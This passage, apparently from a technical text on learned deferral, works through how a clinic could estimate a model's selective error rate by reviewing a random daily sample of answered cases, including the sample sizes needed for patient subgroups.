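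Once the threshold is fixed, the clinic can get the missing evidence by reviewing a random sample of answered cases, as suggested earlier for learned deferral. Reviewers can check ten cases in an hour each day, or 300 cases in 30 days. Those 300 should contain about 6 errors if selective risk is still 2% and about 18 if it has risen to 6%. Checking each group of patients separately takes longer. A group that makes up a tenth of patients would contribute only 30 cases a month, so the clinic would need ten months, or a larger sample from that group, to learn as much about it.
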